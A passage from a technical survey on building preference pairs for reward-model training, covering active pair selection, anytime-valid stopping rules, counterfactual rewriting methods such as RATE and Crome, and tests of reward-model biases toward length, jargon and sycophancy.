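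The experiments compared eight selection methods, including two D-optimal versions, using responses from three language models, two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and five random seeds. Among the others, one picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, another picks those with the largest predicted difference in reward, and a third maximises the variety of the difference vectors without using the predictions. The reward model learned the most from a given number of labels with the D-optimal versions, which also gave the most stable results. These versions did better still with small batches and frequent retraining, which fits the idea that newer answers lead to better questions.

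Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how human fatigue or disagreement would affect the method. The experiments measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Neither measure shows whether the model gives length or correctness the right weight. The last layer also changes with each retraining, so its coordinates don't keep the same meaning from round to round.

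*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) considers systems that must act to produce the behaviour people compare. The paper's algorithm estimates the reward from the answers so far, then draws a slightly different reward at random, with larger changes where the estimate is more uncertain. It trains the system on that reward and collects the resulting behaviour. The random rewards lead to varied behaviour, which keeps adding new kinds of pairs to the pool.

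The algorithm waits until the pool would add a set amount of information, then repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant. It stops once the chosen pairs provide as much information as labelling every pair in the pool once. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it reached the highest reward with far fewer comparisons than the same algorithm without the selection step, though even that baseline needed at most 150. The baseline labelled every pair rather than a random subset of the same size, so some of the saving may have arisen because the algorithm didn't need all the labels. The preferences came from the task's own reward, and the experiments measured performance and the number of comparisons, not the accuracy of the estimated weights.

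*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* has a narrower goal, which is to learn which response wins in every pair. For each pair, the greedy version of its method calculates

width of the uncertainty − |estimated log-odds|,

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. If the result is negative, the interval excludes zero and the likely winner is clear, so the method moves on. It always asks about the pair with the largest value. A D-optimal design might keep measuring a pair whose winner is already obvious, because the size of the preference is still uncertain.

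The paper proves that this can save many labels. Suppose there are ten features and ten pairs that each differ in one feature, with nine weights of 1 and one of 0.1. A rule based only on interval width samples all ten pairs almost equally often until it has settled the hardest one, which takes a number of labels proportional to 10/0.1², or 1,000. The greedy rule soon drops the nine easy pairs and needs a number proportional to 10 + 1/0.1², or 110, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also reports better sample efficiency than existing methods in experiments on real and synthetic preferences, based on measures such as reward-model accuracy and best-of-n selection.

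The winners of those ten pairs would not show which features matter most. The method would establish that annotators prefer longer responses and correct ones, but it would stop before measuring either weight well. An analyst could fix this by adding pairs that set one feature against another. Comparing a long wrong answer with a short correct one in the same tone shows whether length or correctness has the larger weight.

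None of these three methods was designed to estimate the weights of named features. A direct test would simulate annotators with known weights for length, tone and correctness, give adaptive and random selection the same number of labels, and compare the estimated weights with the known ones, as Hauser and Toubia did for laptop bags.

The more elaborate algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses a confidence bound that does not allow the choice of pairs to depend on the answers used in the estimate. It therefore finishes by asking annotators about all the pairs from its main rounds again, and fits the final model to the new answers only. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this relabelling by using a wider confidence region. With a chosen probability, the region contains the true weights in every round simultaneously, even though earlier answers influence later pairs.

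### Stopping a study early

An analyst may also want to use earlier answers to decide when to stop collecting data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed to be checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. If a feature has no effect and the analyst checks after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 19% instead of 5%, and it approaches 100% if the analyst keeps adding batches and checking indefinitely.

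An anytime-valid interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can check after each answer and stop whenever the result is clear. Molitor and colleagues apply these intervals to the average marginal component effect (AMCE) in conjoint experiments.

It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the effect is zero, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play, so the analyst can reject the hypothesis if the money does reach $20. The interval contains every value of the effect that such a series of bets has not yet rejected.

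For a concrete case, suppose a computer draws the length of each response at random, with equal odds. Score a pair +1 if a long response beats a short one, −1 if it loses and 0 if the lengths match. The average score is the estimated AMCE of length, and each score has a variance v of about 0.5 when the effect is small. One standard anytime-valid interval extends either side of the estimate by approximately

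√[v(n + ρ) log((n + ρ) / (0.0025ρ))] / n

where n is the number of pairs and ρ is a number that the analyst fixes in advance to make the interval narrower at small or large samples. The table uses ρ = 100.

| Pairs | Ordinary 95% interval | Anytime-valid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 points | ±16.3 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points | ±9.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.9 points |

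The annotator who always likes length had an AMCE of 11 points. For annotators like this, an analyst who had planned for 2,000 pairs could typically stop after about 400. An ordinary confidence interval would be narrow enough after about 160 pairs, but an analyst could rely on it only if they had chosen that sample size in advance.

If the analyst stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, the estimate tends to be too high by chance, so the analyst should report the whole interval. Checking several features also raises the chance of a false positive. With three features, using a 98.3% interval for each keeps that overall chance to about 5%.

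The calculation above assumes that the computer draws lengths the same way throughout the study. If the analyst also adapts the pairs, some combinations appear more often as the study goes on, and the simple average no longer estimates the same AMCE. The analyst can correct for this by recording each pair's probability of being selected and giving more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be selected. This correction works only if every pair has some chance of being selected (positivity). A rule that always picks the most informative pair would violate that condition, so the computer should choose at least some of the pairs at random.

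## Writing responses that differ in chosen features

Most designs end with a list of feature combinations that somebody has to turn into text. This is easy in a conjoint study, where the features are listed on a card and a laptop's price can be changed without changing its processor or disk. In a written response, editing one feature usually changes others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, but they point out that this requires explicit control over what a language model writes.

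Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Probably Sydney.", which is short, hedged and wrong. Changing one word gives "Probably Canberra.", which differs only in correctness. But a person or a language model asked to correct the answer might well write "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney, which is the largest city." This version is also longer and more confident. The intended difference in length, tone and correctness was (0, 0, +1), but the actual difference is (+1, +1, +1), the same as for the original Australian pair.

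Putting an error into the long answer is even harder. If someone only changes "Canberra" to "Sydney", the next sentence stops making sense, because no government could have chosen Sydney as a site between Sydney and Melbourne. A believable version needs an invented history, so it contains several false statements, while the short wrong answer contains only one.

Careful writing can avoid some of these side effects, but others come with the feature, since hedging and politeness both take words. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), researchers had GPT-4-Turbo change the politeness of users' prompts while changing as little else as possible, and they still expected the length to change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a response rewritten to be longer. The original lists three benefits of exercise in 10 words. The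 rewrite has 41 words, but it also adds technical terms such as "muscular fortification", a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, and a hedge ("may experience"). An annotator who prefers the original might dislike any of these changes.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a way to measure how a feature affects a reward model's scores even though the rewrites are imperfect. The procedure has five steps:

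1. Label each response in a dataset as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each response to the opposite level and change nothing else.
3. Ask the same language model to rewrite the result back to the original level.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all the responses.

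The comparison is between two rewrites, not between the original and a rewrite, because language models tend to make the same unrequested changes to whatever they rewrite. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos, even when instructed to change only the sentiment. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of fixing typos as well as the effect of sentiment. Comparing two rewrites removes the effect of fixing typos, because GPT-4o has corrected them in both.

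The argument can be written as a short calculation. Let the reward be a + b, where a depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and b depends on everything the rewriter disturbs by accident. For a response that starts with the feature,

original − first rewrite = effect of the feature + (b of the original − b of the first rewrite)

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of the feature + (b of the second rewrite − b of the first rewrite).

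The last bracket averages zero if the rewriter's accidental changes come from the same distribution in both directions of rewriting. RATE assumes this, and also that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the feature, which is why the reward splits into a and b. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and approaches the true effect as the dataset grows, provided that both assumptions hold, rewards are bounded, and responses are sampled independently.

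### Tests of RATE

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed features whose true effect they could predict. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. A naive comparison of the two groups' average scores wrongly suggested that starting with a vowel lowers the score. So did comparing each original with a single rewrite. Both errors grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

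In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured how length affected its score. This effect should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed a lot with the selection, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. In a third test, they measured how helpfulness affected a real reward model's score while varying the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on which responses they sampled. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while RATE's stayed nearly constant.

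The choice of method also matters for ordinary data. On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their evidence shows that naive comparisons exaggerate this bias for the models they tested, but RATE measures the effect of length as GPT-4o adds it. Extra words can be padding, repetition or useful detail, which a reward model may score differently.

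### When the errors do not cancel

Correcting an error often adds words, and introducing an error may remove them, so correctness can easily violate the first assumption. Suppose a reward model gives 1.8 points for correctness and 0.2 points for 20 extra words. If the rewriter adds a 20-word explanation whenever it corrects an answer and deletes that explanation whenever it introduces an error, RATE will estimate the effect of correctness as 2.0 points instead of 1.8.

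Other habits build up with each rewrite. If every rewrite adds 20 words, whether it makes the response correct or wrong, the second rewrite is always 20 words longer than the first. Responses that were originally correct then give an estimate of 2.0, because their longer, second rewrite is the correct one. Responses that were originally wrong give 1.6. The average is the true 1.8 if the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Reber and colleagues also report the two groups separately. A gap between them could indicate this problem, although a feature's true effect can also differ between the groups.

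Three published examples show what RATE can and cannot remove. The first row uses a different reward model from the other two, so its scores are on a different scale.

| Feature and response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with a vowel: a film review full of typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
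| Positive sentiment: a request to clarify a question about "task rabbit" | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Positive sentiment: a list of what a criminal justice degree offers | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

In the second row, the language model changed the sentiment but also answered the user's question. The answer stayed in both rewrites, so RATE removed much of its effect. In the third row, the negative version listed what the degree was *unable* to do, which probably made the response false or useless as well as negative. Rewriting it back restored the meaning, so only one of the two rewrites had this side effect, and RATE counted it as an effect of sentiment. The second rewrite scored almost the same as the original, so a return to the original score does not show that an edit changed only the intended feature.

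The method also fails when the feature makes no sense for a response. A neutral question about folding clothes has no clear sentiment, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and they used only datasets where the feature was consistently well defined. They also revised their instructions after finding that GPT-4o often answered responses phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. The wording of the instruction partly defines the feature. "More helpful" could mean almost anything, while "more helpful, with additional relevant information" is narrower but ties helpfulness to length.

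Designers can also show the two rewrites to people. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features, including length and jargon, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The side effects still cancel only on average, so designers cannot tell from a single choice which feature drove that annotator's preference.

Another check is to include pairs in which the rewriter only paraphrases the original. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure is not good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They recommend paraphrases that change about the same share of the text as the edit of interest. This baseline is essential for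 measures that count changes in any direction. It matters less for a feature weight, because random reactions to wording push choices both ways and mostly average out. But if annotators consistently prefer the paraphrase to the original, they are responding to the rewriter's style, and comparing originals with rewrites will bias the weight.

### Matching responses instead of editing them

Another approach is to generate many responses and pair two that differ in the chosen feature but match on others. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used it to test whether human feedback could explain why language models overuse certain words. They first compared two versions of the Llama 3.2 model, one from before and one from after training on human preferences, to find words that the later version used more. The biggest increase was for "nuanced". They then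 built their pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 scientific abstracts to a list of keywords.
2. The later Llama model wrote 500 new abstracts from each list, or 25,000 in total.
3. The researchers removed abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, along with any that contained notorious AI words such as "realm". This left 8,710.
4. They gave each abstract a score for its use of the words they had identified, with more weight on words whose use had increased more.
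5. For each list of keywords, they paired the abstracts with the highest and lowest scores, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences that they could also match on length.

The word-heavy abstracts averaged a score of 7.2 and a length of 105 words, compared with 1.7 and 104 words for the others. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators from the Global South. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or finished too few items, 213 people and 4,039 ratings remained. The remaining participants chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4% of the time.

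This corresponds to log-odds of only 0.10, and the evidence for it is weaker than a simple test suggests. That test finds the difference from 50% highly significant, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval of 49.3% to 55.5% includes an even split. The very small p-value they report for this model comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, not from 50%.

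When the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The pairs with "nuanced" had the largest differences in score, so the preference was not stronger where its supposed cause was strongest. Juzek and Ward noticed this after collecting the data and suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. Another possible explanation is that the score combines several features that affect people differently.

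Matching controlled length well, and using the same keywords kept the topics similar. But the abstracts could still differ in other features that tend to accompany these words. Juzek and Ward mention sentence structures typical of AI writing as one possible example, though they saw no clear pattern when they read the pairs. With an effect this small, even a slight imbalance could matter. Suppose people care only about tone, with a weight of 0.6 on sounding confident, and the two abstracts in every pair differ in tone. If the abstract with more of these words sounds more confident in 58% of pairs, it will be preferred 52.3% of the time, even though the words themselves have no effect.

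Whether pairs are made by rewriting or matching, any leftover difference that tends to go with the chosen feature will bias its weight. Choosing the extremes can make this problem worse. After filtering, there were about 174 abstracts for each list of keywords, and the one with the most overused words is probably unusual in other ways that go with them. Rewriting limits these differences because most of the text can stay the same, but it can leave marks of editing. Matching avoids those marks because both texts come from the same process.

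### Scoring the finished text

Because both methods leave unintended differences, an analyst should score every finished response on all the features in the design and calculate the difference vectors from those scores. For example, a designer might intend to change only correctness but produce corrected responses that are also longer in 60% of pairs. If annotators have weights of 0.6 on length and 1.8 on correctness, the corrected response will win 89% of the time. An analyst who uses the intended vector, (0, 0, +1), will estimate a correctness weight of 2.13. An analyst who uses the vectors calculated from the scores can compare pairs that differ in length with pairs that don't, and recover the weights of 1.8 for correctness and 0.6 for length.

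If the corrected response is longer in every pair, the achieved vectors are all (+1, 0, +1) and the two weights are aliased, as they can be in passive data. The designer then needs to add pairs that differ in length but not in correctness. The designer can discover this more cheaply before paying annotators, by calculating the information matrix from the finished texts. The analysis should also record length as a word count, since a difference of 80 words may have more effect than a difference of 15.

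The achieved differences lack some of the protection that randomisation gives the intended ones. Researchers can randomly choose which responses to correct, but not how many words each correction takes. That number may depend on how difficult the question is, which may also affect how people choose. Both analyses are therefore worth reporting. Analysing the intended differences gives a trustworthy estimate of the effect of telling the rewriter to correct a response, including everything else the instruction changes. Analysing the achieved differences is meant to separate the effects of those changes, but it relies on having measured the right features.

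Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, take a similar approach to texts produced by steering (altering a language model's internal activations to strengthen a feature). The same alteration can have different effects in different contexts, so they measure how strongly the feature appears in the finished text. They also found that steering is "rarely 'surgical'", and they adjust for other differences using an embedding of the text.

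Adjusting for a full embedding can again leave no information about the feature under study, while a cruder embedding may miss features that matter. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes the same conflict as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap, another name for positivity. To address this, Feldman and colleagues remove the information about the feature from the embedding before adjusting for the rest. In simulations with known effects, this gave consistently better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding.

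Scoring rewrites by hand is slow, so researchers often use language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two models rate from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite makes the intended change and preserves everything else. One of these models wrote the rewrites, so it may not notice changes it habitually makes. A single rating also cannot show whether a poor rewrite failed to change the feature or changed something else, so a designer needs a separate score for each feature. Even then, a rewrite that passes the checks may have changed the content or added other differences, as *VoirDire* (2026) points out. That paper uses rewrites to find a language model judge's biases and proves a limit on the resulting error; the limit rises with the size of these imperfections.

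The designer should try rewriting pairs that fail a check before discarding them, then report which kinds of prompt lost the most pairs. If corrections to difficult questions fail most often, discarding every failure will leave mostly pairs about easy questions, and the weights may not apply more widely.

### What readers perceive

A text can score as intended on every measure and still not strike readers that way. Chen and colleagues' study of PRISM shows how large this gap can be. The researchers measured seven attributes, such as factuality and safety, in three ways, and tested whether people who said they cared more about an attribute also gave it more weight in their ratings.

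| Measure of the attribute | Average change in its weight when a person's stated importance rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One text measure designed to match the attribute | 0.08 rating points |
| All twelve text measures, weighted to predict what readers perceived | 0.42 rating points |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 rating points |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the other two are clearly above it. So the choice of measure strongly affects whether people seem to reward what they say they value.

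The text measures did poorly partly because most barely matched what readers perceived. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, which are often names. Its association with how factual people found a response was only 0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for length. Cautious phrases were not clearly associated with perceived safety. Lists and headings were associated with perceived helpfulness, but the survey had not asked about formatting or length.

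One limit of this evidence is that the third measure describes a model's general reputation among other participants, not the particular response a person rated. The 21 models' reputations for different attributes were also closely correlated, so general quality could explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because matching people's priorities with the models' reputations for a *different* attribute gave an average of −0.06 instead of 0.93. The text measures were simple, and better ones might come closer to what people perceive.

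It is safest to name each feature after what actually changed. A designer who adds dates and place names to a response has varied the number of dates and names. If this doesn't affect annotators' preferences, it doesn't follow that they give little weight to factuality, because they may not have perceived any difference in it. In the Australian example, "correctness" should mean that the response names Canberra, whether or not an annotator believes it. Wu and Aji's crowd workers, for instance, missed most of the errors.

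Concrete names may also work better for asking annotators what they want. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven abstract attributes added no detectable information about this weight.

It would be better to estimate the effects of the manipulated features first and study perceptions separately than to put both in the same regression. If length makes a response seem more factual and people choose it for that reason, then length has part of its effect through perceived factuality. Holding perceived factuality fixed would remove that part and make length look less important than it is.

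A separate group of readers can check how people perceive the features by rating a sample of the finished responses on every feature, without choosing between them. In PRISM, participants rated how well a response performed only after choosing it, so their choices may have influenced their ratings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) shows what such a check can reveal, although its participants also took part in the main experiment. The experiment had 240 participants and varied whether an AI assistant personalised its style and whether it personalised its use of context. Participants answered questions about both changes on scales from 1 to 7.

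| Change made by the researchers | Effect on perceived style | Effect on perceived use of context |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised style | +0.51 | −0.35 |
| Personalised context | 0.00 | +2.18 |

Participants noticed each intended change. Personalising the context had no effect on perceived style, but personalising the style may have slightly reduced the perceived use of context (the 95% interval runs from −0.74 to +0.03). The two changes differed greatly in size. If an experiment like this found that context influenced people's choices more than style did, people might have cared more about context, or they might just have hardly noticed the change in style.

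## Training and testing reward models on designed pairs

Designed pairs can identify the feature weights, but a reward model is a neural network that takes text as input, and it may not use the features the designer meant to separate. Researchers have checked whether it does by testing trained reward models on designed pairs and by adding such pairs to the training data.

### Reward models and people on the same pairs

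Bharadwaj and colleagues both trained and tested reward models on designed pairs. Their five features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they compared people's choices on 100 pairs of RATE rewrites with those of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

The reward models chose the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. But the reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

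On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human judgments. On a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Random votes would average 75%, or less if some were ties. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers made those judgments themselves, and they had chosen vagueness as an example of a fault. The jargon result is more convincing because outside annotators made the judgments and the gap between them and the reward models is large.

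Jargon also shows how misleading passive pairs can be. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time (log-odds +0.18). On the designed pairs, the response with more jargon won 20.9% of the time (log-odds −1.33). One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise. But the annotators were also different people, and the rewrites may contain more jargon than ordinary responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that a feature may be more noticeable when little else differs. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to the 54.4% from the passive data than to the 20.9% from the designed pairs.

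Skewed training data cannot fully explain the reward models' preferences, though. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, people's choices had about the same correlation with the feature in the training sample as on the designed pairs, yet the reward models still favoured long and vague responses. They may have learned this from other features that correlate with length, or from the language models they were built on.

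### Retraining on counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response contained a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their scores on a general benchmark.

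| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the response with more of it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 points (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 points (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 points (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 points | +4.7 points (−5.4 to +14.9) |

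Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably too wide, since they are computed as if the results before and after retraining were separate samples, although both come from the same 100 pairs. The pattern still makes sense, because retraining reduced the reward models' preference for every feature, which brought them closer to people only where people liked the feature less than the models did. People's preference for lists already matched the models', so reducing the models' preference could only move them further from people.

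The training examples also don't determine how large the penalty for the added feature should be. The response with the feature loses in every example, so the feature's weight has no finite best estimate, a problem known as separation. The learned weight depends on how many examples the designer adds, how long training lasts and what other data are included.

### How Crome builds its training set

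Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduce Crome, a larger-scale method from Google DeepMind. Its designers specify which features should matter instead of which ones should not. They call the former "causal" and all others "spurious". Crome has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five causal features for each question. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
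2. The same model rewrites answers along one of these features at a time, improving rejected answers and worsening preferred ones. The better version of each answer becomes the winner of a new pair.
3. Crome attaches other pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is of any use there, so a longer or tidier one should not score higher.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts the outcome of each new pair. Crome keeps the pair if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 or 0 for a winner and 0.5 for a tie.
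5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

If Δ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, the loss for a pair that the first response should win is the usual −log σ(Δ). For a tie it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

The filter saves computation by removing pairs that the original reward model already gets right, but it also tends to keep mislabeled pairs, because a good reward model will rank their responses in the opposite order from the label. Crome generates about eleven new pairs for each original one and ends up with about two and a half. If 5% of the new pairs were mislabeled and all of these survived, they would make up 22% of the remaining pairs. Crome also checks the rewrites, which should remove some of the mislabeled pairs.

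Training on the tied pairs also assumes that a reward model that learns to ignore length in irrelevant answers will ignore it in relevant ones. This must hold for a linear reward model, because it has a single weight for length. A neural network could instead learn an interaction, such as rewarding length only in relevant answers, like the annotator who valued length only in correct answers.

### Results with different training sets

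The fairest comparison for Crome is RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions, because their training sets are about the same size. The table shows accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models, all built on Gemma-2-9B. The original pairs come from UltraFeedback. RewardBench is a general benchmark, and reWordBench contains RewardBench items altered in ways that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrasing.

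| Training set | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Original and RRM pairs | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Original and Crome pairs | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the original source would have seen no benefit from either method. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment pointed to the same conclusion.

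Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench came mainly from safety questions, where it scored 10.9 points higher, while on difficult chat questions it scored 3.3 points lower. Some of the benefit depends on which model does the rewriting. In a second type of reward model, which reads both answers together, Crome beat RRM on reWordBench by 8.0 points with Gemini as the rewriter and by 3.2 points with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. Crome may therefore pass on some of Gemini's knowledge of what makes a good answer, as well as separating the features.

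Srivastava and colleagues also tested the single-feature edits without tied pairs. Every version with tied pairs was more robust, so the edits alone did not remove the reward model's reliance on other features.

### Why single-feature edits should help

Crome's theory is about the design matrix, a table with one difference vector per row and one column for each term that the reward might contain. The theory assumes that there are k causal features and any number of spurious ones, all coded −1 or +1. It makes two further assumptions:

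- **Sparsity.** The true reward depends only on causal features and products of two of them, and most of the possible weights are zero.
- **Edits that leave spurious features alone.** Each new pair reverses one randomly chosen causal feature. The other causal features stay fixed, and the edit has no effect on any spurious feature.

No new pair changes both accuracy and clarity, so the product of their columns is zero in every row. The columns are therefore uncorrelated, even if accurate answers in the original data were nearly always clear. More generally, Srivastava and colleagues show that the average product of any two columns is at most about 4/k plus sampling error, whereas in the original data it can be as high as 4. The sampling error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so even thousands of spurious features add little error.

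Low average products do not guarantee low correlations. When only one feature changes at a time, each causal feature differs in only one new pair out of k, so the entries in its own column also get smaller on average. Some correlations do not shrink at all. For example, the columns for accuracy and for accuracy times length are non-zero in the same rows, and their correlation equals the average value of length. If 95% of the answers are long, the correlation is 0.9, and the new pairs can hardly distinguish a reward for accuracy from a reward for accuracy in long answers only.

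The theorem guarantees exact recovery of the weights if few enough of them are non-zero, but its proof requires fewer than k/80 non-zero weights. With Crome's five causal features, this means none of the weights could be non-zero. Srivastava and colleagues say their guarantees indicate a possible mechanism, which seems right.

The assumption about edits is the least realistic, because completing an answer usually lengthens it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious features get "dragged along" with the causal ones, and this is their main reason for adding ties. The theorem does not cover the tied pairs.

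When the assumption holds, the column for length contains only zeros, so the new pairs provide no information about length. The theory gives length a weight of zero because its estimation method is biased toward small weights. The original pairs can supply the missing information. Suppose they all resemble the Australian pair and show, as before, only that the three weights add up to 1.8. On new pairs that differ only in correctness, an annotator who cares only about correctness will choose the correct response 86% of the time. That implies a weight of 1.8 for correctness, which leaves nothing for length and tone. An annotator who cares equally about all three features will choose it 65% of the time, which implies a weight of 0.6 for correctness and leaves 1.2 for the other two combined.

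### Labels from the designer and labels from people

This subtraction works only if the same people judge both kinds of pair. In Crome, nobody judges the new pairs. The designer always labels the correct response the winner, so the new labels are the same for both annotators, and would be the same for a third who cared only about length. Training on these labels teaches the reward model what should count, but gives no evidence about which features influenced any annotator's preferences.

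The same is true of Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining, but not of their test, in which people chose between the designed responses. Those choices gave jargon log-odds of −1.33, a finite target that a reward model could match. They also showed that people liked lists, contrary to the retraining labels. The test used only 100 pairs per feature, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29% for the share who preferred more jargon.

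Designer labels are still reasonable for some features, such as correctness. Wu and Aji's crowd workers often failed to notice errors, and few developers would want a reward model to prefer wrong answers for that reason. Designer labels are much harder to defend for lists or length, where people's preferences may be sensible.

Labels still represent the designer's judgment even when a second model checks them. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one language model rewrites a response so that it should receive the opposite verdict on a stated criterion. An auditor model then compares the rewrite with the original in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if both comparisons support the intended label. This should catch failed rewrites, but the auditor judges them by the designer's criterion.

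A different approach, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the annotators' labels and uses rewrites only to decide how much each pair should count. During training, it alters superficial features of the preferred response, such as its formatting or wordiness, and measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes. Pairs with large changes get less weight, down to a minimum of 10%. On the hardest part of a benchmark that sets style against substance, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with the same training pairs. When the researchers fixed the weights before training began, accuracy fell to 38.5%, probably because the reward model had not yet come to rely on the superficial features. The designer still has to choose which features count as superficial. If annotators truly preferred tidy formatting, the method would give less weight to the pairs that showed it.

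### Looking inside the reward model

Even with ideal pairs and human labels, we still have to check what the trained network does. One idea is to examine its internals. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the values in its final internal representation, which is the sum of the outputs of the network's components. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether these contributions show which components matter in two reward models with 64 components each. For each component, Nadaf replaced its activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measured how much the score changed. The size of a component's contribution did not reliably predict the size of this change. The average rank correlation between them was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. On one pair, the last layer's largest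 component contributed 5.6 points to the difference in score, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

The experiment covered only one pair for each of three kinds of preference, so the exact correlations mean little. A large effect in the first layer is also unsurprising because every later layer depends on it, and a component is not a feature like length or tone. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a breakdown of the score as a causal attribution, even when the arithmetic is exact.

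### Held-out designed test sets

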